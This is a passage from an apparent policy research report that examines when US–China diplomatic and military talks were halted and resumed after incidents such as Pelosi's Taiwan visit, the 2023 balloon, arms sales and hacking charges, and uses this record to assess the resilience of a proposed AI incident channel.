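| Climate | Presidents' meeting in Bali, 14 November 2022 | 101 | Resumed a year earlier |
| DPCT | The Pentagon, 8–9 January 2024 | 521 | 54 |
| Counternarcotics | Beijing, 30–31 January 2024 | 543 | 76 |
| MMCA | Honolulu, 3–4 April 2024 | 607 | 140 |
| Theatre commanders | Video call, 9 September 2024 | 766 | 299 |

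Official documents give all five dates, though the climate date is less firm than the rest. In the White House's *Remarks Prior to a Meeting With President Xi Jinping of China* (2023), Biden placed the Bali meeting "about a year and a day" before Woodside, but that was a meeting of presidents, not climate envoys. Counting instead to Kerry's talks in Beijing, which began on 17 July 2023, gives 346 days. The DPCT date comes from the Pentagon's report, the counternarcotics date from the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Counternarcotics Working Group* (2024), and the MMCA date from U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024), the American headquarters for the region. The date of the commanders' call comes from Smith's *Readout of Commander U.S. Indo-Pacific Command call with PLA Southern Theater Commander* (2024). Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, gives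 the date as 10 September, which it already was in Beijing.

These figures understate the gap for the two regular military meetings, the DPCT and the MMCA. Counting from the last session before the halt, each went more than two years without meeting.

The differences between the eight measures come mostly from what the presidents settled and when. After Bali, Beijing resumed the climate talks but kept the military talks suspended. *US must respect China's core interests* (Jiang, 2022) reported that on 29 December 2022 Chinese defence ministry spokesperson Tan Kefei was still saying that Washington "must show sincerity and take actions" first. The balloon affair of February 2023 then set back the wider repair of relations. Later that year the ministry named three obstacles to high-level military talks: arms sales to Taiwan, American reconnaissance flights near China's coast, and US sanctions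 on China's defence minister. It also maintained that military communication "has not stopped", and pointed to China's attendance at an American-hosted meeting in Fiji, according to the South China Morning Post's *China spells out ‘obstacles’ to resuming high-level military talks with the US*.

At Woodside in 2023, the two countries agreed to resume several of the suspended channels. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) announced the return of high-level military communication, the DPCT, the MMCA meetings, the theatre commanders' calls and counternarcotics cooperation, as well as an agreement to hold talks on AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists the same military items, to be resumed "on the basis of equality and respect", a phrase missing from the American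 text. Neither document announced an end to the other three suspensions, which covered repatriation, legal assistance and transnational crime.

After that, the channels resumed at very different speeds. It made sense for the DPCT to go first, because part of its purpose is to schedule other exchanges. The MMCA followed in the spring, with eighteen officials from each side, according to CNN (2024). The commanders' call took ten months. During that time, Chinese forces injured several Filipino servicemen in clashes at Second Thomas Shoal, a disputed reef in the South China Sea, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. and Chinese Military Leaders Meet to Defuse S. China Sea Tensions*. The call may have taken longer because Beijing was reluctant to let operational commanders speak for themselves, or because the channel was new.

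When the call took place, Admiral Samuel Paparo spoke to the head of China's Southern Theater Command, which covers the South China Sea. Paparo said he hoped to talk to the other theater commanders too. Global Times described the call as completing the restoration of all the military mechanisms agreed at Woodside. That is formally correct, but the call did not include the commander most likely to matter in a Taiwan crisis, the head of the Eastern Theater Command, whose forces had fired missiles around Taiwan in 2022.

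The order in which the channels returned is discouraging for an incident channel, because the one closest to it in purpose, direct talks between commanders whose forces might collide, came back last. No military channel on the list reopened until the presidents agreed, so the length of a halt depended heavily on when they next met.

### Proportionate warning or reckless gesture

Pelosi ranked third in the American political system, flew in on a US military aircraft and called her visit official, although Washington had promised in 1979 to keep its relations with Taiwan unofficial. Wang argued from these facts that the trip was a serious breach and that China's measures were "justified, lawful, necessary and proportionate". Caixin's *China Says Cutting Military Exchanges Is a ‘Necessary Warning’ to U.S* (2022) reports that the defence ministry called the military cancellations a "necessary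 warning". China Daily reported that a Chinese embassy spokesperson said Beijing had warned of "major disruptions" to cooperation well in advance, and that "the US cannot represent the whole world".

The administration answered that nothing about the visit was new. The press secretary said that members of Congress decide for themselves where to travel and that an earlier Speaker, Newt Gingrich, had gone to Taiwan 25 years before (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre, August 5, 2022*, 2022). Campbell called the visit a "pretext" for a pressure campaign that Beijing had wanted anyway. Kerry, Campbell and Secretary of State Antony Blinken all said that suspending climate talks punished the world, not the United States. Blinken also called the military channels "vital for avoiding miscommunication", according to VOA.

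Washington probably overstated its case on climate. China's emissions depend on decisions it makes at home, and it kept negotiating at the United Nations. The halt did damage joint work, such as the group announced in Glasgow, but slowly. John Podesta, a former climate adviser to Barack Obama, was more measured, telling E&E News that the halt would not stop others from trying to make progress but would make the negotiations much more difficult.

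The argument about accidents is stronger, though hard to prove. Indo-Pacific Command calls the MMCA working group its "primary means" of discussing safety at sea and in the air with the PLA. In the autumn of 2023, while the group was still suspended, the Pentagon accused Chinese pilots of many risky manoeuvres near American and allied aircraft (The Washington Times, 2024). When the group met again, the officers had several years of incidents to discuss. A yearly meeting might have discouraged some of that flying, but it could not have helped a pilot or captain during an encounter, and the two militaries had no known collision while the meetings were suspended. The unreturned calls of August 2022 were the graver risk, and Beijing's list of measures did not include them.

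Beijing showed some restraint. It left trade, the embassies and the summit alone, and its sanctions on Pelosi were mostly symbolic. But a proportionate response is normally related to the offence, and Beijing also suspended legal assistance in criminal cases and cooperation against the fentanyl trade, neither of which had any obvious connection to her visit.

### What the freeze won

Beijing won no visible concession on Taiwan. A week after the list appeared, Campbell promised further naval transits of the Taiwan Strait, continued help for the island's defence and new trade negotiations with Taipei. At Woodside the White House said that its one-China policy had not changed, and Biden told reporters afterwards that it was "not going to change" (White House, *Remarks by President Biden in a Press Conference*, 2023). Xi was still asking him to "stop arming Taiwan". The Chinese account records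 Biden's assurance that he did not support Taiwanese independence, but Campbell had said the same in August 2022, a week into the freeze. By the Woodside meeting, one of the defence ministry's three obstacles had disappeared, but only because Beijing itself had dismissed the sanctioned minister.

It is harder to rule out that China's response deterred later visits. The next Speaker, Kevin McCarthy, met Taiwan's president in California in April 2023 instead of flying to Taipei. If China's reaction to Pelosi's visit influenced that choice, the missile launches must have mattered far more than the loss of the Defense Policy Coordination Talks (DPCT).

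Counternarcotics is the exception. In the week of the Woodside summit, the US Commerce Department removed a forensic institute belonging to China's police ministry from its list of restricted buyers. Washington had listed the institute in 2020 over alleged abuses in Xinjiang, and Beijing had complained that the listing obstructed cooperation on drugs. Beijing had closed the channel over Taiwan, where Washington would not change its position, and reopened it with a concession on an older, narrower complaint unrelated to Pelosi's visit. An AI channel could follow the same course. At Woodside Xi also objected to American export controls on technology, and relief from those would be an obvious demand for Beijing to make in exchange for resuming AI talks, whatever had caused the halt.

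## Case evidence from 2023: the balloon, a postponed visit and an unanswered call

In 2014 and 2022 Beijing halted talks and Washington asked to resume them. In February 2023 Washington acted first. A Chinese balloon crossed North America in the week before Secretary of State Antony Blinken was due in Beijing, and he postponed the trip. An American fighter then shot the balloon down, and China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Blinken made the trip within five months, but the two defence ministers did not talk for more than a year.

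### From Alaska to the Atlantic

The US government knew about the balloon for four days before the public did. Pentagon officials gave the timeline at a hearing published as the Senate Appropriations Committee's *The People's Republic of China's High Altitude Surveillance Efforts* (2023). NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command, tracked the balloon into Alaskan airspace on 28 January. It drifted over Canada and re-entered the United States on 31 January. Aides briefed President Biden that day, and he asked for ways to shoot it down.

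Members of the public first saw the balloon on Wednesday 1 February, from an airliner and from the ground in Billings, Montana, a state with nuclear missile silos. That day, according to *Statement From Secretary of Defense Lloyd J. Austin III*, Biden authorised the military to bring the balloon down once this posed no undue risk to people below. Commanders advised waiting. The balloon was about 200 feet tall and carried a payload the size of a small airliner.

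On Thursday 2 February, after the Billings newspaper published photographs of the balloon, the Pentagon called reporters to a briefing at less than an hour's notice, according to the Washington Examiner's *China expresses surprise as 'spy balloon' floating over Montana casts shadow* (2023). The White House had preferred to say nothing, to protect Blinken's trip. A senior defence official played down the threat, telling reporters that the balloon had "limited additive value" over what Chinese satellites could already collect (The Washington Times, 2023).

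China first explained the balloon on Friday 3 February, in the evening in Beijing and the morning in Washington. The same day, the United States postponed Blinken's visit, hours before he was due to fly, and Biden approved a plan to destroy the balloon over the sea. At 2.39 p.m. on Saturday 4 February, an F-22 hit it with a missile six nautical miles off South Carolina. Within hours, Austin asked to speak to the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe.

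The visit therefore stayed on the calendar while only officials knew about the balloon, and was postponed two days after the first public sighting. Publicity was probably the main reason, though the balloon had also become more worrying as it neared the missile fields. Similar balloons had briefly crossed the continental United States at least three times under the previous administration without disturbing diplomacy, because NORAD had not detected them at the time.

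### A spy balloon that had probably lost its way

The United States and China disagreed about what the balloon was for and whether China had meant it to fly over US territory. Both accepted that it was Chinese, whereas in 2014 China had denied the hacking altogether.

China's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Unintended Entry* (2023) described the balloon as a civilian airship used mainly for weather research. The ministry said the airship had limited ability to steer and westerly winds had carried it far off course. It said China regretted the entry, which it attributed to "force majeure", a legal term for events beyond a party's control.

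Washington said China was using the balloon to spy on strategic sites. Two days after the shoot-down, General Glen VanHerck, NORAD's commander, said he thought its path was deliberate and that it could manoeuvre to catch winds leading to places of interest. Erickson (2023) reproduces the briefing in *Gen. Glen VanHerck, Commander, North American Aerospace Defense Command*. According to PBS, a senior State Department official said on 9 February that the balloon carried equipment for collecting signals and belonged to a PLA-run fleet that had targeted more than 40 countries.

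The American account of China's intent soon became less certain. On the day of the State Department's statement, a Pentagon official, Jedidiah Royal, told senators that the operation was not "purely a mistake". But Biden said in an interview the same day that the flight was not a major breach and that he did not think China's leaders had known where the balloon was. By 14 February, American intelligence officials were considering whether China had sent it to watch Guam, a US territory in the western Pacific, before winds blew it off course.

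What the balloon had collected took longer to settle. In April unnamed officials told NBC that it had gathered electronic signals from military sites and sent them home. The Pentagon would not confirm this. DW's *Chinese spy balloon did not collect information, US says* reported that on 29 June the Pentagon's press secretary, Brigadier General Pat Ryder, said the balloon could collect intelligence but had not done so over the United States, and that American countermeasures had helped prevent it. Good Morning America reported that the balloon had not transmitted any data to China either. In September General Mark Milley, the retiring chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the balloon's motor could not have overcome the winds at that height.

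On this evidence, the balloon was built for spying and probably crossed the United States by accident. If so, the first American statements correctly identified its purpose but were probably wrong that its route was deliberate. Beijing was largely right that it had strayed off course, but wrong about what it was for. The Pentagon took 145 days after the shoot-down to give its considered answer on whether the balloon had collected intelligence.

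### Washington puts off a visit

Blinken said the flight violated American sovereignty and international law, and that its timing, on the eve of his visit, had damaged the talks he had planned. He promised to go when conditions allowed, so the trip was postponed, although several press accounts say he "canceled" it.

Beijing hardly objected. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on US Annoucement of the Postponement* (2023), the Chinese Foreign Ministry pointed out that neither side had ever announced a visit and said China respected Washington's decision. On the day of the postponement, a ministry spokesperson had told reporters she had no information about the trip, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Cloud reader or spy balloon*. The plan was easier to drop because Beijing had made no public commitment to it.

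Blinken had reasons to go anyway, since the visit was meant to reduce tension and he could have raised the balloon in person with the officials best placed to explain it. But the balloon might have crowded out every other topic, and Americans would have seen their secretary of state shaking hands in Beijing while it was still over the United States. Congress was unlikely to accept that. On 9 February the House of Representatives condemned China by 419 votes to none. At a Senate hearing the same day, Lisa Murkowski of Alaska told the witnesses how angry she was, and members of both parties attacked the administration for not shooting the balloon down sooner.

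Washington had objected in 2022 when Beijing made unrelated talks depend on conduct over Taiwan. Its own response in 2023 was milder, because it postponed one visit and left other talks alone. But that visit would have covered far more than airspace. Washington had also wanted it to happen, which shows that a government can put off talks it wants when its public is angry.

### Beijing declines a call

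China expressed regret on Friday evening, but by Sunday morning in Beijing, after the shoot-down, its Foreign Ministry was protesting against "a clear overreaction" (*The Foreign Ministry Issues Statement on the US Claim*, 2023). Fortune (2023) reported that Xie Feng, then vice foreign minister and later ambassador in Washington, complained that the United States had attacked an airship that was about to leave US airspace.

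On 7 February, Pentagon spokesperson Ryder disclosed that Austin had asked to speak to Wei immediately after the shoot-down and that China had declined. He added that the United States remained committed to open lines of communication (Bertuca, 2023, *China declines U.S. request for defense chiefs to speak after balloon incident*). Two days later, China's defence ministry spokesperson, Tan Kefei, explained the refusal, saying that by using force the United States had "failed to establish the required atmosphere" for talks between the two militaries (Jiang, 2023, *China rejects US' phone call proposal*).

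The Pentagon saw a call as a safety measure that was most useful when relations were bad, while Tan described it as something that depended on good conduct and that Washington had forfeited. China's foreign ministry had taken much the same position in August 2022.

Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023) explains that the line set up under the 2008 agreement is really a procedure for one government to ask the other for a call or video conference between senior officials over encrypted links. The agreement allows the other side 48 hours or more to respond, though the two sides can talk immediately. The equipment worked. David Sedney, who negotiated the arrangement for the Pentagon, said that Chinese staff picked up when Americans made test calls or rang with holiday greetings. On anything sensitive, he said, they would promise to call back once their leaders were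 ready to talk, and then "[n]othing would happen".

Chinese officials sometimes did not pick up at all. Kristen Gunness, who was advising the US Navy's top officer in March 2009, recalled that the phone "just rang" while Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship. Officials spoke about 24 hours later. Gates did not use the defence line during that confrontation, so someone else probably placed the call. In 2023 Beijing at least replied to Austin, but he still did not get the conversation he wanted.

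A successful test of a hotline is weak evidence that anyone will use it in an emergency, because a real call, unlike a test, needs someone with permission to speak. Kevin Chen, writing for the Singapore research school RSIS, reports the common view that Chinese officials have little freedom to talk to Americans on their own authority. He adds that Beijing may see answering early as giving in. Fortune reports that Chinese leaders suspect hotlines help Washington escape the consequences of its provocations.

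Beijing does take some calls. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Milley called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, to assure him that the US government was stable and would not strike China. They spoke for more than an hour. Chen attributes Beijing's willingness to talk largely to its uncertainty about what was happening in Washington. In February 2023 Chinese leaders had much less to learn from a call, because the US had already shot down the balloon and announced it. If Beijing takes calls when it wants information, it might be more likely to take one about an AI incident it did not understand than it was to take the one about the balloon.

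The balloon incident cannot show whether a similar incident would close a healthy set of military talks, because Beijing had cancelled its main military talks six months earlier. Wei might have taken the call if relations had been better. But the 2022 cancellations did not include the telephone line, and Austin and Wei had met in Cambodia in November 2022, so Beijing made a new decision in February when it refused to use a channel that was formally open. ItRefused only the Pentagon. Royal told the Senate hearing that American diplomats had contacted China during the flight, again about Blinken's trip, and once more after the shoot-down to explain it.

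### How contact came back

Blinken met Wang Yi, China's most senior diplomat, at the Munich Security Conference on 18 February, two weeks after the shoot-down. The meeting was bad-tempered. Wang had called the American reaction hysterical in public that day, and Blinken told him that such a flight must never happen again. Still, the meeting showed that both governments would talk on neutral ground well before either would host the other.

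The two governments began to repair relations on 10 and 11 May, when Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, spent more than eight hours in talks with Wang in Vienna. Neither side had announced the talks beforehand. Ten days later Biden dismissed the episode as a "silly balloon" and predicted a thaw, although neither government had withdrawn its account of the balloon.

The thaw did not extend to the defence ministers. In early May the Pentagon invited Wei's successor, Li Shangfu, to meet Austin at the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual security conference in Singapore that both would attend from 2 to 4 June. China declined at the end of May, according to CBS News' *China declines invitation to meet with U.S. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin*. Dawn reported that China's foreign ministry would not confirm the refusal, but a spokesperson said the United States knew "clearly" why military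 communication was difficult.

The difficulty was a set of US sanctions that predated both the balloon and Pelosi's visit. In 2018 Washington had blacklisted Li, who then ran the PLA's equipment department, over purchases of Russian fighter aircraft and missiles. China made him defence minister in March 2023. The Pentagon argued, correctly, that the sanctions did not legally prevent him from meeting Austin. Beijing objected on grounds of status, because it did not want its minister to negotiate with a government that was punishing him personally. Biden said in May that lifting the sanctions was under negotiation, but the State Department contradicted him the next day. Li and Austin shook hands at a dinner in Singapore but had no substantive talk.

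Blinken landed in Beijing on 18 June, nineteen weeks later than originally planned, and met Xi Jinping the following day. He asked China to restore the military channels, but it did not agree. Ten days after he left, the Pentagon published its finding that the balloon had collected nothing, so the finding cannot have made the visit possible.

The defence ministers took far longer to resume contact. Beijing removed Li in October 2023, and the presidents agreed at Woodside in November to restore military contacts. Austin spoke to the next minister, Dong Jun, on 16 April 2024, 437 days after Wei's refusal. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Readout of Secretary of Defense Lloyd J. Austin III's Call* (2024) records the video call. The halt that Beijing had attributed to "atmosphere" lasted more than three times as long as the other. By its end, the stated obstacle had changed from the shoot-down to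 the sanctions, which shows that a channel closed over one incident can stay closed for a different reason.

### As a model for an AI incident

An AI incident could easily begin with something as ambiguous as the balloon. If American investigators found a Chinese-made AI agent copying files inside a power company's network, China could admit that the agent was Chinese and truthfully say that nobody had sent it there, but many Americans would not believe the explanation.

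Beijing may have been slow to explain the balloon because its senior officials did not know much about it. Chen writes that Beijing did not answer the first American queries and then shared information slowly, apparently thinking the matter minor. According to leaked American intelligence files, the flight surprised parts of the Chinese government. A foreign ministry would be in an even worse position if a private laboratory had lost control of a model, because it would have to ask the company what had happened. An incident channel could allow for this by letting officials acknowledge a warning before they can explain anything. Officials who are expected to explain an incident on the first call, but can't yet do so, will be tempted not to answer.

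The side that finds the problem may also prefer to stay quiet. VanHerck said that watching the balloon had let the United States learn what the balloon could do, and that this was well worth the time. The choice was reasonable, but it used up the days when the two governments might have dealt with the matter privately. A security agency that discovered a foreign AI system in its country's networks would have the same reason to observe it and say nothing. The channel would then go unused even though neither side had suspended it.

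Officials have much less room to maneuver once the public knows about an incident. The visit was postponed about two days after the balloon was sighted over Montana. At the Senate hearing, Brian Schatz of Hawaii suggested announcing that the United States would meet any deliberate military intrusion with immediate force. Lieutenant General Douglas Sims replied that other countries might apply the same rule to Americans, and that "once you take a shot you can't get it back". Between 10 and 12 February, American fighters shot down three more objects over the United States and Canada. Officials soon judged that these were probably private and unconnected with China. After a first serious AI incident, investigators would probably be just as quick to mistake an ordinary software failure for a second one, and the incident channel would have to carry false alarms as well as real ones.

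The balloon case differs most from an AI incident in the danger involved. The balloon hurt nobody, its flight was nearly over when Blinken postponed his visit, and the US had shot it down before Austin asked for a call. Both governments could therefore wait, as they could over the hacking charges in 2014. If damage from an AI incident were still spreading, Beijing would have a strong reason to answer, provided it believed the caller.

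## Counting the record: incidents since 1989 that did and did not stop talks

The 2014 indictment, Pelosi's visit and the balloon are well known partly because talks stopped afterwards, so they can't show how often incidents stop talks. Working that out also requires counting the provocations after which the two governments kept meeting, which are much less well documented.

### Fifteen halts

The table lists the main occasions since 1989 when one government stopped, postponed or refused official talks after an incident. Most rows up to 2011 are based on Kan's history of military contacts. The table omits port calls and exercises, such as the naval exercise that the Pentagon dropped China from in May 2018. It also omits the many requests for meetings that Beijing ignored.

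| Date | Who halted | Trigger | What stopped | First resumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1989 | US | Tiananmen crackdown | Military contacts | Autumn 1993 |
| May 1995 | China | US visa for Taiwan's president | The rest of an air force commander's visit | August 1995 |
| May 1999 | China | Bombing of the Belgrade embassy | Military contacts | January 2000 |
| April 2001 | US | EP-3 collision | Many military contacts | Late 2002 |
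| October 2007 | China | Arms sales to Taiwan | Annual MMCA meeting | February 2008 |
| October 2008 | China | Arms sales to Taiwan | Military exchanges | February 2009 |
| January 2010 | China | Arms sales to Taiwan | Some military exchanges | March 2010 at the earliest |
| September 2011 | China | Arms sales to Taiwan | Several visits and drills | December 2011 |
| May 2014 | China | Indictment of PLA officers | Cyber working group | December 2015 |
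| September 2018 | China | US sanctions on a PLA department | A naval chief's visit and a joint staff meeting | October 2018 |
| August 2022 | China | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Eight forms of contact | November 2022 onwards |
| February 2023 | US | The balloon | Blinken's visit | June 2023 |
| February 2023 | China | The shoot-down | A defence ministers' call | April 2024 |
| July 2024 | China | Arms sales to Taiwan | Arms control consultations | None by January 2025 |
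| November 2024 | China | Arms sales to Taiwan | One defence ministers' meeting | September 2025 |

China imposed twelve of the fifteen halts, and eight of those twelve concerned Taiwan. The halts varied greatly in seriousness. In May 1995 the head of the PLA's air force left the United States five days early after the Clinton administration let Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, visit his old university. In May 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after mistaking it for a Yugoslav military supply facility, and the PLA broke off contacts for more than eight months.

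Of the incidents in the record, the 1999 Belgrade embassy bombing comes closest to a lethal accident for which one side was clearly responsible. President Clinton apologised, and in July Washington agreed to pay $4.5 million for the Chinese casualties, but the military talks did not resume quickly. A telephone line between the two presidents had existed for a year, but Jiang Zemin did not take Clinton's call until a week after the bombing. Yet a Chinese delegation that included PLA officers was in the United States from 9 to 20 May to discuss air traffic control, and it toured an American air base on 18 May. Chinese officials apparently let this technical visit continue while their government was refusing political contact.

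When Washington sanctioned Li Shangfu and his PLA department in September 2018, Beijing recalled its navy's commander from a visit to the United States and postponed a meeting of the two joint staffs, but the two countries' defence ministers met in Singapore within four weeks. The same sanctions helped to keep the defence ministers apart for many months in 2023.

### The arms control halt of July 2024

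US and Chinese officials met in Washington on 6 November 2023 to discuss arms control and non-proliferation, the first such talks in several years. The US side proposed ways to reduce nuclear risks and waited for a substantive reply. On 17 July 2024 Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, said China would hold off discussing a second round. He blamed continued US arms sales to Taiwan, most recently a $360 million package of armed drones announced in June. The State Department replied that Beijing was following Russia in refusing to discuss arms control while other disputes remained open.

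The suspension of the arms control consultations is the halt most relevant to the AI Dialogue. The consultations were new and had met only once. They brought together civilian officials and experts to discuss a technology that could do enormous harm to both countries. They also served an American aim more than a Chinese one, since China has far fewer warheads and has long resisted discussing them. China therefore had little to lose by suspending them. Beijing had suspended arms control consultations before, in 1999, along with military contacts.

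Beijing kept other channels open that summer. Jake Sullivan visited in August and met a senior Chinese general, and the two countries' theatre commanders held their first call in September. China therefore halted the consultations while it was widening military contact, which suggests that it singled them out. Halting them makes sense as a response to arms sales, since a government can say that it will not discuss limiting weapons with a country that is arming its opponent. AI talks have no such obvious connection to Taiwan, but neither did the climate talks that China suspended in 2022.

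In November China's defence minister, Dong Jun, refused to meet Lloyd Austin at a conference in Laos, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. Washington had announced radars and air defence systems for Taiwan worth up to about $2 billion in late October. A senior American defence official told Robertson that he doubted the stated reason, and recalled the other grounds China had given since 2022. His doubt is reasonable, because the arms sales did not stop a more important meeting that same week, between Xi Jinping and President Biden in Peru. Dong was China's third defence minister in three years, serving during a purge of the PLA, and he may have had reasons of his own for staying away.

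### Provocations that stopped nothing

Kan's chronology records what the two militaries did month by month, which makes it useful for finding incidents that did not stop contact. The Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995 and 1996 is the best example. The PLA cut the air force commander's visit short and then, in July, fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, but by the end of August one of its regional commanders had met the American defence secretary in Hawaii. In March 1996 China fired more missiles, close to Taiwan's two main ports, and the United States sent two aircraft carriers. A Pentagon official was in China from 9 to 17 March, during the firings, to sign a memorandum on military medicine.

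Contacts also continued through some quieter disputes. China's naval commander toured the United States in April 2000 while American and Taiwanese officials held their yearly arms sales talks in Washington. That July, Israel cancelled the sale of an airborne radar system to China under American pressure. Within days, Chinese officials received the American defence secretary in Beijing, complained to him about the cancelled sale, and signed an agreement with him on environmental research.

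Washington has also restricted contacts after some incidents but not others. It did so after the 2001 collision, but when Chinese vessels harassed American surveillance ships in March and May 2009, President Obama called for more military contact. A Chinese warship nearly collided with the USS *Cowpens* in December 2013, and six months later the Chinese navy joined an American-led exercise off Hawaii for the first time.

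The two sides sometimes made progress even during a halt. In November 2007, a month after refusing the MMCA meeting, Beijing agreed to the defence telephone line. Later that month, it turned an American aircraft carrier away from Hong Kong.

These examples show that a shared channel can survive a serious crisis, but they can't tell us how often incidents stop talks, because nobody can list every event that might have angered one side. For example, the PLA has for years called American reconnaissance flights near China's coast an "obstacle" to military contacts. If each flight counts as an incident, there have been thousands, and the share that stopped talks is practically zero. Calculating a meaningful rate requires a clearly defined type of incident that can be dated.

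### Twelve arms packages

Large arms sales to Taiwan come close to that, since the Pentagon publishes each notice to Congress. Twelve packages from 2007 to 2025 were worth at least $1 billion, counting two sets of notices sent in the same week of October 2020 as one.

| Notice to Congress | Value | What happened to talks |
|---|---|---|
| September 2007 | $2.2 billion | China refused the annual MMCA meeting |
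| October 2008 | $6.5 billion | China halted military exchanges |
| January 2010 | $6.4 billion | China halted some military exchanges |
| September 2011 | $5.9 billion | China put off several visits and drills |
| December 2015 | $1.8 billion | No known halt; China threatened sanctions on the makers |
| June 2017 | $1.4 billion | No known halt; the top US officer visited in August |
| July 2019 | $2.2 billion | No known halt; trade talks met in Shanghai three weeks later |
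| August 2019 | $8 billion | No known halt; defence ministers met in November |
| October 2020 | $4.2 billion | No known halt; officers held crisis communication talks days later |
| September 2022 | $1.1 billion | Beijing had already cancelled the main military talks |
| October 2024 | $2 billion | China's defence minister refused a meeting |
| December 2025 | $11 billion | No known halt; the presidents met in Beijing in May 2026 |

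Beijing halted some talks after five of the twelve cases. The package of September 2022 is a poor test, because the Pelosi freeze had left little for China to suspend. Without it, the share is five in eleven, or 45 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could be very different. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of underlying rates compatible with the count, runs from 21 to 72 per cent by Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

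The answer also depends on what counts as a halt. In 2011 the PLA put off mostly drills and visits, and it hosted senior defence talks that December, so it arguably never stopped talking. In 2007 and 2024 it refused one meeting each time.

| Counting rule | Halts and packages | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All packages of $1 billion or more | 5 of 12 | 42% | 19–68% |
| Without September 2022 | 5 of 11 | 45% | 21–72% |
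| The same, with 2011 recoded as no halt | 4 of 11 | 36% | 15–65% |
| The same, with only the broad halts of 2008 and 2010 | 2 of 11 | 18% | 5–48% |
| Notices of any size since 2007 | 6 of about 40 | 15% | 7–29% |

The last row includes small arms sales, such as spare parts, which Beijing usually answers with a protest. It also includes the July 2024 halt to arms control talks, which the $1 billion threshold excludes. Adding that halt to the large packages without also adding the small sales that did not stop talks would inflate the rate.

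A change over time matters more than any of these choices. China halted something after each of the first four packages, but after only one of the seven later ones that came when military talks were open. If the five halts had fallen at random among these eleven packages, all of the first four would have been followed by a halt about 1.5 per cent of the time. That figure makes the pattern look somewhat stronger than it is, because the dividing line was chosen after looking at the data. Still, China's response probably did change. From 2015 Beijing increasingly threatened or punished the American companies that made the weapons, and after the $11 billion package it imposed sanctions on twenty of them and held large exercises around Taiwan. It seems to have suspended no official channel over that package, which The Straits Times calls the largest ever.

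China could still suspend talks, as it did over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and twice over arms sales in 2024. But its responses to later arms packages show that it has other options, and it may prefer them when it has business to do with the US president in office.

The intervals treat the packages as independent draws from one unchanging process, which they are not. Washington also decides when to send a notice, and it has often held one back. German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan* counts earlier disruptions in 2005–2006, 2007–2008 and 2011–2015, and says that American fears for cooperation with Beijing were often responsible. The table therefore includes only the packages that Washington was willing to send. Those it held back might have provoked a harsher response, so the risk from an ill-timed sale is probably higher than the count implies.

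### Charges against hackers

After the 2014 indictment, the US Justice Department announced charges against hackers with alleged clear links to the Chinese state on at least eight more occasions up to the end of 2025: in October and December 2018, February and July 2020, July 2021, March 2024, and March and July 2025. None led to a known suspension of talks. Including the 2014 indictment, which did, the rate is one in nine, or 11 per cent, with an interval of 2 to 44 per cent.

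The February 2020 charges are the closest parallel to those of 2014. Prosecutors again charged serving PLA officers, this time accusing four of stealing the personal data of nearly half of all Americans from the credit agency Equifax. China again denied the accusations, but it did not suspend any talks.

This low rate is weak evidence that an accusation about conduct inside a computer network is much less likely than an arms sale to stop an AI channel, because by 2018 there was no cyber dialogue left to suspend. The ministerial dialogue that replaced the working group held its third and last round in December 2016. Its successor, the Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue, seems to have met only once, in October 2017. Counting only accusations made while a dedicated cyber channel was active leaves one case, from 2014, and raises the rate from 11 to 100 per cent.

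One doubtful case could change even that rate. In November 2017, eight weeks after the Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue met, prosecutors charged three men from Boyusec, a security company in Guangzhou. They did not accuse the Chinese government, although private researchers had tied the firm to China's Ministry of State Security. Neither government announced a suspension. The rate is one in two if the case counts as a trigger without a halt, and two in two if the dialogue's disappearance counts as a silent halt. The dialogue may well have lapsed, though, because relations were worsening over trade. How often an accusation closes the talks on its own subject is unknown, and two cases are too few to estimate it.

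The charges are better evidence about channels on other subjects. In July 2021 the United States and its allies jointly accused China's security ministry of hacking, and within a week the American deputy secretary of state was holding talks in Tianjin. The charges of March 2024 came nine days before the two militaries' MMCA meeting in Honolulu, which went ahead. None of the nine sets of charges visibly closed a military, climate or presidential channel, though with so few cases the true rate could be as high as 30 per cent. On this evidence, an accusation over AI would be unlikely to stop the two militaries from talking, but the AI Dialogue itself would be at much greater risk.

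### The summit threat of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, the Japanese agency Kyodo quoted unnamed sources as saying that China had threatened to cancel that month's summit over new arms sales to Taiwan. The Straits Times carried the report. China had not announced Xi's visit, but President Trump had publicly set a date and a state dinner, and the report described him as eager for diplomatic achievements before the midterm elections in November. The threat had some force because cancelling would have embarrassed Trump more than Xi.

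The sale at issue was the stalled $14 billion package. Congress had informally cleared it in January, according to the German Marshall Fund, but the White House had never sent the formal notice. In May, Trump called arms sales "a very good negotiating chip." *Taiwan says it has not been told by US of arms sales* (Blanchard and Lee, 2026) reported that he said he was undecided about the package after that month's summit in Beijing. The administration put it on hold. Xi came to the White House on 24 September. The package was still on hold in mid-November, the month the presidents met again in Shenzhen.

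China never had occasion to carry out its threat, because Washington did not do what China had warned against. The episode therefore counts as neither a suspension nor a triggering incident that failed to cause one, and it should not be recorded as evidence that Beijing bluffs.

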